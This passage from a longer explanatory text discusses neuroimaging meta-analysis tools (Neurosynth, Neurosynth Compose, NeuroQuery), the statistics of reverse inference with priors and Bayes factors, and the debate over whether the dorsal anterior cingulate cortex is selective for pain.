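To correct for scarce data, the 2011 method added two imaginary studies for each term, one with activation at the voxel and one without, so that a few results could not produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This hardly affects the results for "pain", but it raises the posteriors of rare terms at voxels that are seldom active. Suppose a rare term has 20 studies and one of them reports activation at a voxel, the same 5 percent as among the other studies. The posterior should be 0.5, but the correction changes 1/20 to 2/22 and raises the posterior to about 0.64. As a safeguard, the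 published maps showed posteriors only where a separate test found a significant association, and left out voxels active in fewer than 3 percent of studies.

### The uniformity and association tests

Neurosynth's website offers two maps for each term, and neither shows probabilities. Both show z-scores from chi-square tests.

The uniformity test uses only the studies with the term. It compares how many of them report activation at a voxel with how many would if their activations were spread evenly through the gray matter. If an average of 4 percent of the pain studies reported activation at each voxel, about 21 of the 516 would report it at a given voxel by chance. At the imaginary voxel, 103 do, which gives a z-score of 18.5.

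The association test uses the whole two-by-two table to test whether studies with the term report activation at the voxel more often than studies without it. If the term and the activation were unrelated, about 29 of the pain studies would report activation there, but 103 do. The chi-square statistic is about 213, which gives a z-score of 14.6. The rare term with activation in four of 20 studies would have a z-score of only 3.1, despite having the same Bayes factor.

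The difference between the tests is clearest for voxels with different base rates. All three voxels in this table are active in 20 percent of pain studies.

| Share of other studies active | Uniformity z | Association z | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18.5 | 14.6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 20 percent | 18.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 30 percent | 18.5 | −4.9 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

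The uniformity test cannot distinguish the three voxels because it does not use the other studies, even though activation at the third voxel is evidence against pain. BrainMap's behavioral profiles have the same weakness.

Yarkoni and colleagues found that several frontal regions were consistently active in studies of pain and emotion, but were active even more often in studies of other topics, so activation there lowered the probability of either term. Activation in working memory studies was most consistent in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the dorsal medial frontal cortex, but most selective in the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. The amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stood out as selective for emotion. For pain, the strongest results in the insula moved from the front to the back when the analysis took studies of other topics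 into account.

The site used to call the two maps "forward inference" and "reverse inference". Neurosynth's developers later renamed them and said the old names had been a mistake, because those terms refer to probabilities and the maps show z-scores. As in BrainMap's profiles, the z-scores rise with the amount of data, so a common term can score higher than a rare one that is more selective.

The developers use chi-square tests because the usual alternative, running thousands of random permutations for each map, would take too long with so many terms. They set the threshold so that, on average, about 1 percent of the voxels shown should be false positives, but they have not thoroughly checked this threshold against permutation tests.

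### How accurate the method was in 2011

Yarkoni and colleagues tested the extraction of coordinates on studies from the 2006 and 2007 volumes of *Cerebral Cortex*, whose peaks people had already entered by hand in the SumsDB database. The software found 2,929 of the 3,501 peaks, or 84 percent. Most of the misses came from faulty code in the web pages' tables.

The software also extracted 405 peaks that were not in SumsDB. On inspection, 299 of these were real, which left 106 errors among the 3,334 extracted peaks, or about 3 percent. Yarkoni and colleagues report this as a specificity of 97 percent, but the share of extracted items that are correct is more often called precision. All the tables came from one journal, so the error rate may be higher in other journals.

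Correct coordinates can still come from the wrong contrast. Yarkoni and colleagues checked 265 studies that often used words for pain or touch and found that only 163 had a contrast that directly tested either one. Most of the others were on related subjects, such as empathy for another person's pain or the effects of real and sham acupuncture. After the team also removed unsuitable contrasts from the remaining papers, 3,944 of the original 8,246 peaks (48 percent) were left.

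The maps were nevertheless much alike. The team ran a standard meta-analysis on 66 of the hand-checked studies, all of which compared pain with a baseline. The resulting map correlated at 0.84 across voxels with the automatic map for "pain". When both maps were limited to their strongest voxels, 65 percent of the voxels that appeared in either map appeared in both. This is good evidence that the map for a broad topic can be reliable despite a lot of irrelevant data. The comparison does not test coordinate extraction, however, because the 66 studies came from the automatically extracted set, so both maps used many of the same peaks.

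The automatic maps also resembled published meta-analyses of working memory, emotion and pain. Yarkoni and colleagues thought that finer distinctions, such as pain versus empathy for pain, would still require hand coding.

They then tested whether the software could identify a topic from brain activity, using a naive Bayes classifier. For each term, the classifier calculates how probable the observed value at each voxel is and multiplies these probabilities together, then chooses the term with the highest result. They had it sort studies between two terms at a time, using every pair of 25 common terms. It averaged 72 percent correct across the 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. "Pain" was especially easy to distinguish, with more than 74 percent correct against every other term, but the classifier could not tell "executive" from "working memory". They excluded studies that often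 used both terms of a pair, which probably made the task easier than sorting ordinary papers.

The classifier also did well at identifying whether each of 281 maps from individual volunteers came from a study of working memory, emotion or pain, even though it had been trained only on published coordinates.

| Contrast | Maps | Maps of this type identified | Other maps correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
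| n-back task against rest | 94 | 94 percent | 80 percent |
| Negative against neutral photographs | 108 | 70 percent | 86 percent |
| Intense against mild heat | 79 | 65 percent | 98 percent |

Guessing would identify 33 percent of the maps correctly. A "pain" label was more trustworthy than the 65 percent suggests, because the classifier rarely gave it to other maps. By these figures, about 93 percent of its "pain" labels were correct, compared with about 70 percent of its "working memory" labels. The n-back maps were the only ones with rest as the control condition, so they contained activity common to many demanding tasks. The classifier may have recognized some of them by general mental effort rather than by memory.

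Choosing among three topics, each represented by roughly a third of the maps, is also much easier than the usual reverse inference, which has far more candidates, each with a lower prior probability.

### Why the decoder gives no probability

The most popular way to interpret a new brain map with Neurosynth is its "decoder", which ranks terms by the Pearson correlation, r, between each term's map and the new map. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when voxels with high values in one map also tend to have high values in the other. Neurosynth's pages for individual locations give the same kind of score for each term, comparing its map with a map of the regions connected to the chosen location.

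Suppose a new map correlates at 0.35 with "pain" and 0.30 with "touch". A correlation measures how similar two patterns are, so 0.35 does not mean a 35 percent chance that the volunteer was in pain. The calculation contains no prior for any term. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a map can correlate well with "pain", "painful" and "noxious" at the same time. Some term will always come first, even if the database has no term for what the volunteer was doing.

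To turn the 0.35 into a probability, a researcher would need to know how often maps from pain studies have about that correlation with the "pain" map, and how often maps from other studies do. If 40 percent of pain maps and 10 percent of other maps did, the Bayes factor would be 4, and the researcher could combine it with a prior as before. The decoder doesn't provide either percentage. An ordinary significance test for the correlation doesn't help, because it would treat more than 200,000 voxels as independent observations when neighboring voxels have nearly the same values.

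The naive Bayes classifier produces a probability, but the same dependence makes it unrealistic. If three neighboring voxels are each four times as likely to be active in a pain study as in an emotion study, the classifier multiplies the three ratios and gets 64 to 1 in favor of pain, even if a single peak made all three active. One sphere contains about 500 voxels. Yarkoni and colleagues knew that the probabilities were biased and relied only on which term was most probable.

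### Neurosynth Compose

Neurosynth currently lists 507,891 activations from 14,371 studies and has maps for 1,334 terms. It has probably stopped growing. *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* used a July 2018 version with 11,406 studies, but by 2022 *Regional gene expression patterns are associated with task‐specific brain activation during reward* already reported 14,371. The site's developers describe the project as unfunded. They also removed a custom-analysis tool, partly because users were reading too much into its results and sometimes publishing them.

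Development has moved to a new platform, Neurosynth Compose. De La Vega (2023) announced its beta release that October in *Announcing*, a message to the project's mailing list. Kent, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosynth Compose*, describe it as a compromise between hand coding and full automation. Software collects the studies and coordinates, and researchers decide which of them belong in a meta-analysis.

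A user searches the database or imports a list of papers, then screens them against inclusion criteria. The platform records each exclusion, following the PRISMA guidelines for systematic reviews. The user then checks the extracted coordinates and can separate them by contrast or by group of volunteers, which are distinctions the original Neurosynth loses. For instance, a researcher could keep the n-back paper's memory contrast and leave out its comparison of written with spoken letters. Finally, the user picks a method, such as ALE, and runs the analysis with NiMARE on a local computer or online.

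The underlying database, NeuroStore, is much larger than the old one, with 37,648 studies and 1,345,780 coordinates. Software searches PubMed Central, a free archive of papers, for new studies every month. No one has checked most entries. By the time Kent and colleagues wrote, users had edited more than 5,400 of them, or about one study in seven if nobody edited the same study twice. Users had also added more than 5,700 studies and started nearly 850 meta-analyses, and the platform had 2,000 registered users.

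An earlier project, BrainSpell, asked experts to correct coordinates and attracted few contributors. Kent and colleagues expect Compose to do better because its users need accurate entries for their own research. Users may disagree about how to code a paper, so an edit creates a new version and leaves the original unchanged. By default, other users see the most recently edited version, which may not be the most accurate.

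Compose also offers an association test, which compares the user's chosen studies with a large reference set such as the original Neurosynth database. Careful selection improves only one column of the two-by-two table, because the "term not used" column still comes from automatic extraction, which pools contrasts and deactivations.

Kent and colleagues are testing large language models as a way to extract details of methods and volunteers from papers, with researchers reviewing the output. They also plan to support meta-analysis of complete statistical images instead of peaks, which Neurosynth Compose's *A free and open platform for neuroimaging meta-analysis* still listed as a future feature in August 2026. That work depends partly on whether laboratories share their images.

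## How the prior changes the answer: pain and the anterior cingulate

A public argument about Neurosynth's default prior of 0.5 began in December 2015. Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger, psychologists at UCLA, had used Neurosynth to work out what the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) does. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that the database could not support their conclusion.

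The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, above the fibers that connect the two halves of the brain. Researchers report activity there in studies of pain, conflict between competing responses, executive control (directing one's own thoughts and actions) and salience (noticing what stands out). Like the insula, the dACC is active in so many tasks that its activity seems to indicate nothing in particular.

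### The case for selectivity

In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) blamed this impression on forward inference. They took 21 terms from Neurosynth, which then held 10,903 studies. Three terms were about pain ("pain", "painful" and "noxious"). The other 18 represented rival accounts of the region: executive control (with terms such as "working memory" and "effort"), conflict ("error", "Stroop") and salience ("detection", "visual"). In Neurosynth's uniformity maps, every term was linked to at least some of the dACC. In the association maps, which also take into account studies that don't use the term, only the three pain terms covered much of it.

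They then compared four terms at eight equally spaced points along the middle of the dACC, counting a z-score above 3.1 as significant.

| Term | Studies | Points with a significant z-score | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 410 | 7 | 11.98 (within the dACC) |
| executive | 531 | 0 | 6.67 (anywhere in the brain) |
| conflict | 246 | 1 | 5.46 (anywhere in the brain) |
| salience | 222 | 0 | 6.09 (anywhere in the brain) |

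At all seven points, the z-score for "pain" was also significantly higher than those for the other three terms. To test this, they divided the difference between two z-scores by √2. They also ranked all of Neurosynth's several hundred psychological terms by z-score at each point. "Pain" came first at six of the eight points. At another it came second to "clinically", and at the remaining point it was not in the top 20, although "chronic pain" came first.

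Lieberman and Eisenberger concluded that pain is the best single description of what the dACC does. More tentatively, they proposed that the region responds to threats to survival in general, including hunger, breathlessness and social rejection.

They based their tests on z-scores because small samples can inflate posterior probabilities. They also warned that, because of the prior, a posterior of 0.82 did not mean an 82 percent chance that an activation came from a study using the term.

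### Strength of evidence and size of effect

Yarkoni (2015) replied in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* that a z-score measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the size of the association. For example, a drug trial with 3,000 patients can produce a smaller p-value than a psychotherapy trial with 100, even if the psychotherapy works better.

A second post, *Still not selective*, gives a numerical example. Suppose one term has a probability of 0.65 based on 1,000 studies, and another has 0.80 based on 100. Tested against 0.5, they get z-scores of 9.5 and 5.9. Dividing the difference by √2 gives about 2.5, which favors the first term at the usual 0.05 significance level even though the second has the larger effect. This falls short of the stricter threshold of 3.1, but the value would be about 5 if the first term had 2,000 studies.

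Lieberman and Eisenberger replied, in a response Yarkoni quotes, that they wanted to know how much evidence had accumulated for each term and had never meant to compare effect sizes. A coin that lands heads twice in two tosses has a higher rate of heads than one that lands heads in 51 percent of 10,000 tosses, but two tosses are too few to trust that rate. They also pointed out that "motor" and "working memory" had more studies than "pain" and hardly appeared in the dACC, while "noxious", with only 85 studies, covered more of it than any of the cognitive terms. Yarkoni responded that a few examples cannot rule out an effect of sample size, and that a valid test has to include the uncertainty of each estimate.

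The choice between z-scores and effect sizes makes little difference when comparing pain with conflict, because pain is higher on both. At the point (0, 26, 26), the posteriors were 0.80 for pain and 0.61 for conflict, which correspond to Bayes factors of 4 and about 1.6.

The choice matters more for the ranking of all terms. When Yarkoni ranked them by posterior probability instead, "pain" dropped from first place at most voxels in the dACC. At (0, 22, 26), for example, the posterior probability was 86 percent for "experiencing", 82 percent for "pain" and 81 percent for "empathic". At (4, 10, 28), the top terms were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned". But this ranking has the opposite bias, because the top terms among some 3,000 will tend to be rare ones whose estimates happen to be too high. Some of the other high-ranking terms, such as "nociceptive" and "heat", are closely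 related to pain.

Neurosynth's site advises users to pay more attention to z-scores than to posteriors, which is good advice for deciding whether a term and a voxel are associated at all. Yarkoni accepts z-score maps as a basis for loose claims, for instance that a region is associated with spatial navigation. But z-scores are the wrong measure for deciding which of two associations is stronger, or how probable a mental process is, so the site's advice does not support Lieberman and Eisenberger's argument.

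### The missing rivals

The comparison also left out well-known accounts that link the dACC to fear, reward and autonomic control, the regulation of involuntary functions such as heart rate. Yarkoni compared the analysis to asking people whether they prefer green, fuchsia, orange or yellow, and then announcing that green is the only color people like. Neurosynth's association maps for fear, reward and autonomic control all had significant voxels in the dACC. Lieberman and Eisenberger had themselves reported a smaller cluster there for fear than for pain, and one for reward near the front.

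Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that fear and autonomic responses belong with pain in a family of distress-related processes, so they were not really rival explanations for activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). Many fear experiments use electric shocks, which might explain the overlap. The two researchers had chosen executive control, conflict and salience as the alternatives to pain because others had used those ideas to explain away the region's response to pain. Yarkoni pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse, since pain might activate the dACC because it is frightening or raises the heart rate. A researcher who favored fear could then leave out pain on the same grounds.

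Yarkoni also compared topics directly. For each pair of topics, the analysis used only studies about exactly one of the two, and tested which group reported activation at each voxel more often. Pain studies reported activation in parts of the dACC more often than studies of emotion or touch did. The contrasts did not separate pain from salience, fear or autonomic control.

Lieberman and Eisenberger objected to excluding the studies about both topics. They argued by analogy that people with depression but no anxiety are unusual, so comparing them with people who have only anxiety is a poor way to compare the two conditions. Yarkoni invited them to suggest a better test that was still statistically valid.

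The lack of a difference between pain and salience is weak evidence in any case, because these contrasts use only a few hundred studies and, as Yarkoni acknowledged, often miss real differences. Lieberman and Eisenberger also made this kind of mistake. They treated the lack of significant results for conflict and salience as evidence that the dACC has little to do with either, but a significance test cannot establish that an effect is absent.

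The results also depended on the version of the database. By the time of the dispute, an update had removed about 1,000 studies from Neurosynth and added about 1,500, bringing the total from 10,903 to 11,406. The number of fear studies rose only from 272 to 298, yet Lieberman and Eisenberger noticed that fear had a stronger presence in the dACC than when they wrote their paper.

### Strong and weak selectivity

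Part of the disagreement was about the word "selective". In their reply, Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished two meanings:

- **Strong selectivity:** pain, and only pain, activates the dACC.
- **Weak selectivity:** pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other terms of interest do.

They said they had meant "selective" in the weak sense and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in their title. They added that Yarkoni and colleagues had used "selective" the same way in 2011, when comparing only working memory, emotion and pain.

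Yarkoni thought the earlier usage was clear from its context, whereas Lieberman and Eisenberger promised the "best general psychological account" of the region in their abstract. Weak selectivity also depends on which terms a researcher finds interesting. By choosing suitable rival terms, a researcher could use Neurosynth to show that the dACC is selective for fear, for reward or for autonomic control, and all three claims could be true at once.

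Yarkoni instead proposed calling a region selective for a function if it has a robust association with that function and a negligible association with every other readily available candidate function, provided that the analysis covers the main functions other researchers have suggested. By this standard, the dACC is not selective for pain. The standard is still somewhat vague because researchers can disagree about what counts as negligible. They can avoid setting a cutoff by reporting a Bayes factor and the studies used for comparison.

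### Two priors for the same activation

A researcher who accepts that pain has the strongest association with the dACC still needs a prior to infer pain from a scan. This can be the uniform prior of 0.5 that Neurosynth uses for every term, or an empirical prior, which is the share of studies in the database that use the term. According to Yarkoni, the empirical prior was about 3.5 percent for "pain", 16 percent for "memory" and 18 percent for "motor".

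Yarkoni used the same activations to map the posterior probability of "pain" across the brain with each prior. With the empirical prior, the highest values, in the back of the insula, were about 15 to 20 percent, and most voxels in the dACC were at 10 percent or less. With the uniform prior, the values ranged from about 70 to 90 percent.

The imaginary pain voxel from the account of Neurosynth shows how this happens. Its Bayes factor of 4 gave a posterior of 0.80 with the uniform prior. With a prior of 0.035, the calculation is:

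prior odds = 0.035 / 0.965 = 0.036

posterior odds = 4 × 0.036 = 0.145

posterior probability = 0.145 / 1.145 = 0.13

This matches the share of pain studies among all studies with activation at the voxel. The table gives the posterior for several other priors, with the Bayes factor held at 4.

| Prior for pain | Reason for choosing it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A purely visual task | 0.04 |
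| 0.035 | Pain's share of the database | 0.13 |
| 0.16 | Pain is as common as "memory" in the database | 0.43 |
| 0.35 | Pain is ten times as common as in the database | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | Neurosynth's default | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | A task that very probably causes pain | 0.97 |

The z-score would be the same in every row.

The empirical prior also changes which term is most probable. Yarkoni compared "pain", "motor", "working memory", "reward" and "fear", and found that the best guess for a study with dACC activation was "motor" by a wide margin, even though "pain" had higher z-scores in most of the region. This does less damage to Lieberman and Eisenberger's case because 18 percent of all studies use the word "motor", so it would have a posterior of 18 percent even at a voxel unrelated to movement. "Pain" reaches only 13 percent at a voxel with a Bayes factor of 4. A ranking based on the empirical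 prior therefore largely reflects what researchers study most, whereas one based on the uniform prior shows which term the activation favors most but does not account for how rare that term is.

Both priors give the probability that a term appears in an abstract, not that a mental process occurs in people's heads, and the words in an abstract are only a proxy for what the volunteers experienced. The empirical prior depends on how many researchers chose to scan people in pain, and Yarkoni conceded that pain could be ten times as common in life as in the database. The uniform prior is no more realistic, because if each of 3,000 terms had a probability of 0.5, the average abstract would contain 1,500 of them.

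A researcher with a new scan can instead base the prior on the task. Pain is very likely if a hot probe was on the volunteer's arm and very unlikely if the task was silent reading, and a Bayes factor of 4 would not reverse either judgment. The activation is most informative when the task leaves doubt about whether the volunteer was in pain. In the table, for instance, it raises a prior of 0.35 to 0.68. But researchers seldom know the prior that precisely, so Yarkoni considered it almost impossible to draw meaningful reverse inferences in individual studies.

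### Counting the studies by hand

In *Pain in the ACC?*, a letter whose signatories included Yarkoni and Poldrack, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016) tried to get around the problem of words in abstracts by sorting studies by hand. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain, (0, 10, 34), and found 647 studies in the database with activation within 8 mm of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and sorted those studies by topic. Only 12 percent were about pain. Half were about cognition, 20 percent about social and emotional processes, and 19 percent about bodily sensations, including touch and pain. The rest were irrelevant or hard to classify.

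The 12 percent is a posterior probability with an empirical prior, so it is compatible with the high posteriors in the original paper. If 3.5 percent of all studies are about pain, finding 12 percent among those with activation implies a Bayes factor of about 3.8. With a prior of 0.5, that would become a posterior of 0.79. (The conversion is rough, because the 3.5 percent comes from words and the 12 percent from hand coding. Sampling error alone would also allow anything from about 8 to 16 percent.)

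Wager and colleagues also cited evidence from outside Neurosynth, including recordings from individual neurons. These show that only a small minority of dACC neurons respond to pain, while others respond to attention, movement or expected rewards. They considered it a mistake to look for a one- or two-word description of some 550 million neurons.

Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) argued for what they called "fair priors" in *Reply to Wager et al*. By their count, pain studies made up 18 percent of 240 studies at the same point. They objected more strongly to comparing raw shares, because some cognitive terms had up to five times as many studies as the pain terms. Suppose the database contains 500 pain studies, 20 percent of which report activation at a voxel, and 2,500 memory studies, 5 percent of which do. Memory studies then account for 125 of the activations and pain studies for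 100, although a pain study is four times as likely to report one.

Torre and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of studies on each term. After the adjustment, pain accounted for 34 percent of the expected activations at the point, compared with 7 percent for the largest cognitive term. When they compared equal numbers of pain, executive, conflict and salience studies, the average posterior probability for pain across the whole dACC was 0.68.

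The adjustment is reasonable for comparing how strongly different topics activate the dACC. It does not make pain the likely explanation for a new activation, because it assumes that every topic is equally common instead of using the actual mix of studies. The 34 percent also depends on which topics are included. Adding fear or reward would lower pain's share, and leaving them out of the original comparison made pain look more distinctive.

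### Several functions in each subregion

The dispute was about the dACC as a whole, but the dACC could contain smaller areas that are more selective. *Large-Scale Meta-Analysis of Human Medial Frontal Cortex Reveals Tripartite Functional Organization* (De la Vega, Chang and colleagues, 2016) looked for such areas in 9,721 Neurosynth studies. It grouped voxels by which other parts of the brain tended to be active in the same studies. This divided the inner surface of the frontal lobes into three zones and then into nine subregions.

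They used 35 psychological topics instead of single terms. Each topic is a group of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. For each subregion, they calculated how much more common each topic was in studies that reported activation there than in studies that did not. They published the results as logarithms. The table converts their 95 percent intervals to ordinary ratios for the four subregions of the middle zone, which overlaps the dACC. A ratio of 1 means no association.

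| Subregion | Pain | Fear | Reward | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper back | 1.3–2.2 | 0.9–1.5 | 0.7–1.1 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Upper front | 1.2–2.0 | 0.7–1.2 | 0.7–1.1 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Lower back | 3.0–4.5 | 2.0–3.3 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Lower front | 1.8–3.0 | 1.5–2.5 | 1.3–2.2 | 1.0–1.3 |

Pain was associated with all four subregions, most strongly with the lower back one. But conflict and inhibition, the two topics that represented cognitive control, were also associated with all four. The lower subregions were also associated with fear and reward, and the upper ones with working memory. De la Vega and colleagues found no subregion anywhere in the medial frontal cortex that was activated by only one topic.

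They also tested how well the topics could predict whether a study activated a subregion, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen study with activation than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUC was 0.54 with the single best topic for each subregion and 0.61 with all 35 topics.

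They took the improvement as a sign that selectivity is low. That is plausible, but 0.61 is close to chance, so much of what determines a study's activations is missing from the topics. Noise in Neurosynth's labels and coordinates would lower both figures, even if the brain were more orderly than those figures imply. The study is not fully independent confirmation of the critics' view, because it used the same database and Yarkoni and Wager co-wrote it.

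### What survived the dispute

The association between pain and the dACC remained, especially toward the back of the region. Yarkoni had never disputed it, and thought that parts of the dACC probably play a greater role in some aspect of pain than in many other candidate processes, such as conflict monitoring. The strength of the association is less certain, because pain is easy to induce in a scanner, which may produce unusually strong results. Yarkoni also agreed that conflict, salience and executive control do not adequately explain what the dACC does.

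Lieberman and Eisenberger also correctly pointed out that the 2011 Neurosynth paper had mislabeled a point in the supplementary motor area as dACC, which lies just below it. They suspected that the whole field shared this confusion, because the uniformity map for the term "dACC" peaks in the supplementary motor area. Yarkoni admitted the error but showed that the association map for "dACC" lies within the correct boundaries. The uniformity map peaks where it does because so many studies of all kinds report activation in the supplementary motor area.

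The claim that the dACC is selective for pain holds only in the weak sense, relative to the rivals that Lieberman and Eisenberger chose. The data do not support inferring pain from dACC activity alone. This affects an influential 2003 study in which Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague scanned 13 people while they were being left out of a game. The researchers concluded, partly from activity they placed in the dACC, that social rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. According to Yarkoni, Neurosynth has no significant association with "pain" at any of the medial frontal points they reported. Lieberman and Eisenberger cite a later meta-analysis of 33 rejection studies, whose strongest result was at a point in the dACC where "pain" is the top term. This is better evidence that rejection activates a pain-related area, but it does not show that rejection and physical pain share a mechanism,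 because many other processes activate the same area.

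## NeuroQuery and other models linking text to brain maps

Neurosynth tests one term at a time, so it is little help to a researcher whose subject is rare or takes several words to describe. For example, one published contrast compares reading made-up words with reading strings of consonants. In *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping*, Dockès, Poldrack and colleagues (2020) searched about 14,000 papers for work related to this contrast. Only 29 contained all of the words "reading", "pseudo", "word", "consonant" and "string", and an ALE meta-analysis of those 29 gave an empty map at any realistic threshold.

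NeuroQuery accepts any text and predicts where in the brain a study matching that text would report activation. This is forward inference, from a description to the brain. Other models go from a brain map to text, the direction reverse inference requires, but their scores are hard to interpret as probabilities.

### Full papers instead of abstracts

To build NeuroQuery, Dockès and colleagues downloaded about 149,000 articles from PubMed Central and the publisher Elsevier. Their software found usable coordinates in 13,459 of them, with 418,772 peaks in total. Neurosynth had slightly more articles and peaks at the time, but it drew on 60 journals, compared with NeuroQuery's 458, and used only the abstracts. NeuroQuery's full texts contain about 75 million words, while Neurosynth's abstracts contain 4 million. As a result, 2,779 papers in NeuroQuery mention "color", compared with 236 abstracts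 in Neurosynth. Many of those papers mention color only in passing, so the model has to learn how much weight to give each mention.

The team compared the quality of the coordinates using the 8,692 papers in both databases. The extracted coordinates differed for 1,961 of them (23 percent), and the team checked 40 of these by hand.

| | Neurosynth | NeuroQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with false coordinates | 20 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
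| Papers with missing coordinates | 28 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

These error rates come from papers where the two tools disagree, which are the most likely to contain errors, so they are not overall rates. If the 40 papers are typical of the disagreements, and neither tool errs where they agree, false coordinates affect about 11 percent of the shared papers in Neurosynth and 2 percent in NeuroQuery. The sample was small, and it was not random because the team took the first 40 papers in order of PubMed number.

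Unlike Neurosynth, NeuroQuery treats every coordinate as MNI, even when the paper used Talairach space, which can misplace a peak by up to a centimeter. It also pools the peaks from all of a paper's tables, so, like Neurosynth, it cannot separate one contrast from another.

### How little the field's term lists overlap

Dockès and colleagues built NeuroQuery's vocabulary from the region names in 12 brain atlases and five existing lists of terms. The Cognitive Atlas lists mental processes and tasks. MeSH contains the headings that PubMed uses to index articles, and the team took its branches on neuroscience and psychology. NeuroNames covers brain anatomy, and NIF comes from a general project to organize neuroscience data. The fifth list comes from Neurosynth. Each row of the table gives the percentage of one list's terms that also appear in the others.

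| List (number of terms) | Cognitive Atlas | MeSH | NeuroNames | NIF | Neurosynth | NeuroQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Atlas (895) | – | 14 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 68 |
| MeSH (21,287) | 1 | – | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| NeuroNames (7,146) | 0 | 9 | – | 29 | 1 | 10 |
| NIF (6,912) | 0 | 12 | 30 | – | 1 | 10 |
| Neurosynth (1,310) | 9 | 14 | 5 | 5 | – | 98 |

Some of these gaps are harmless. There is no reason to expect a list of anatomical structures to overlap with a list of mental processes, and MeSH includes inverted forms such as "Dementia, Frontotemporal" that authors rarely write. The gap between the Cognitive Atlas and Neurosynth matters more, because researchers use both to name mental processes. Neurosynth has no map under the same name for 86 percent of the Cognitive Atlas's terms.

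The last column shows how many terms researchers use. NeuroQuery keeps every term that appears in at least 0.05 percent of its papers, which leaves 7,547. About a third of the terms in the Cognitive Atlas appear less often than that, including "facial trustworthiness recognition" and "potential monetary reward". An expert-built list of mental processes, like the one Poldrack called for in 2006, is therefore hard to use for searching the literature if authors don't adopt its terms.

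The choice of word also affects the result. "Calculation", "arithmetic", "computation" and "addition" are closely related, but testing each separately produces empty or nearly empty maps for some of them.

### From a query to a map

NeuroQuery turns each paper into a list of 7,547 numbers, one per term. Each number is the term's frequency in the paper multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer terms:

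weight = (mentions / words in the paper) × (1 − log of the share of papers that contain the term)

With natural logarithms, the second factor is about 1 for a word found in every paper and 6.2 for a word found in 76 of them. Half of the vocabulary appears in fewer than 76 papers. The program calculates these weights separately for the title, abstract, keywords and full text, then averages them, so a word in the title counts for more than one in the methods.

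It also turns each paper's peaks into a density map, replacing every peak with a Gaussian blob about 9 mm wide at half its height. Every map sums to the same total, so a paper with 300 peaks has no more influence than one with ten.

A regression then links the two. At each of about 28,000 voxels, it predicts the density as a baseline plus a sum over terms, in which each term's weight is multiplied by a coefficient. With thousands of overlapping terms, ordinary regression would mostly fit noise. NeuroQuery therefore uses ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimize:

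squared prediction error + λ × sum of squared coefficients

The constant λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. A first fit gives every term a coefficient map of the brain. The map is strong for "auditory" but weaker for "attention", partly because "attention" has several meanings. The program keeps only the terms whose maps are more than two standard deviations stronger than average, about 200 in all. It then refits the regression with those terms alone, penalizing the ones that barely qualified most heavily.

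A user may still ask about any of the other 7,300 or so terms. To handle these, NeuroQuery uses non-negative matrix factorization, which describes every paper as a mixture of 300 topics. Terms that belong to the same topics count as related. The program stores the strength of these relations in a table T, in which each row adds up to 1. A query keeps 90 percent of its weight and passes 10 percent to related terms:

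S = 0.9 I + 0.1 T

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a query unchanged. The whole prediction is then:

ŷ = B P Sᵀ q

From right to left, q is the query as a list of term weights, Sᵀ spreads some of that weight to related terms, P keeps only the 200 or so well-mapped terms, and B holds their coefficient maps. The result, ŷ, is the predicted map.

For example, "prosopagnosia", the inability to recognize faces, appears in only 25 of the corpus's abstracts, so it is probably not among the 200 selected terms. If T gave it relations of 0.30 with "face" and 0.10 with "fusiform" (a region on the underside of the brain that responds to faces), smoothing would give those terms weights of 0.03 and 0.01. The next step would discard "prosopagnosia" itself, along with any other unselected terms. The prediction would then be 0.03 times the map for "face" plus 0.01 times the map for "fusiform".

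As its last step, NeuroQuery divides the prediction by its estimated standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the weights, so the tiny weights don't produce a faint map. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the same result. Readers therefore can't tell from the map's strength that the evidence is indirect. In this example, the map shows where studies of faces report activation, but it can't show how people with prosopagnosia differ from other people. Dockès and colleagues recommend such maps for choosing regions to examine in a new study, but consider them less suitable for asserting that studies of prosopagnosia activate a particular area.

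In the NeuroQuery paper's own examples, "aphasia", a loss of language, gets a sensible map because the model borrows from "speech" and "language". "Agnosia", a failure to recognize things that can affect any sense, gets a map of the visual system because most research on it concerns vision. None of the terms closest to "ADHD" is well mapped, so the model relies on distant ones and highlights mostly the cerebellum. The website warns users about the ADHD result. It also displays the terms behind each map, and checking them is the best way to spot a bad map.

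### How well the predictions hold up

NeuroQuery makes predictions about papers it has not seen, so Dockès and colleagues could test it directly. They trained it on 90 percent of the papers, gave it the text of the remaining 1,300 or so, and measured how probable the coordinates in those papers were under its maps. They repeated this with 16 random splits. NeuroQuery did better than plain ridge regression, Neurosynth, and GC-LDA, a topic model that Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*. Dockès and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Neurosynth means little, because Neurosynth was never designed to combine the words of a whole paper.

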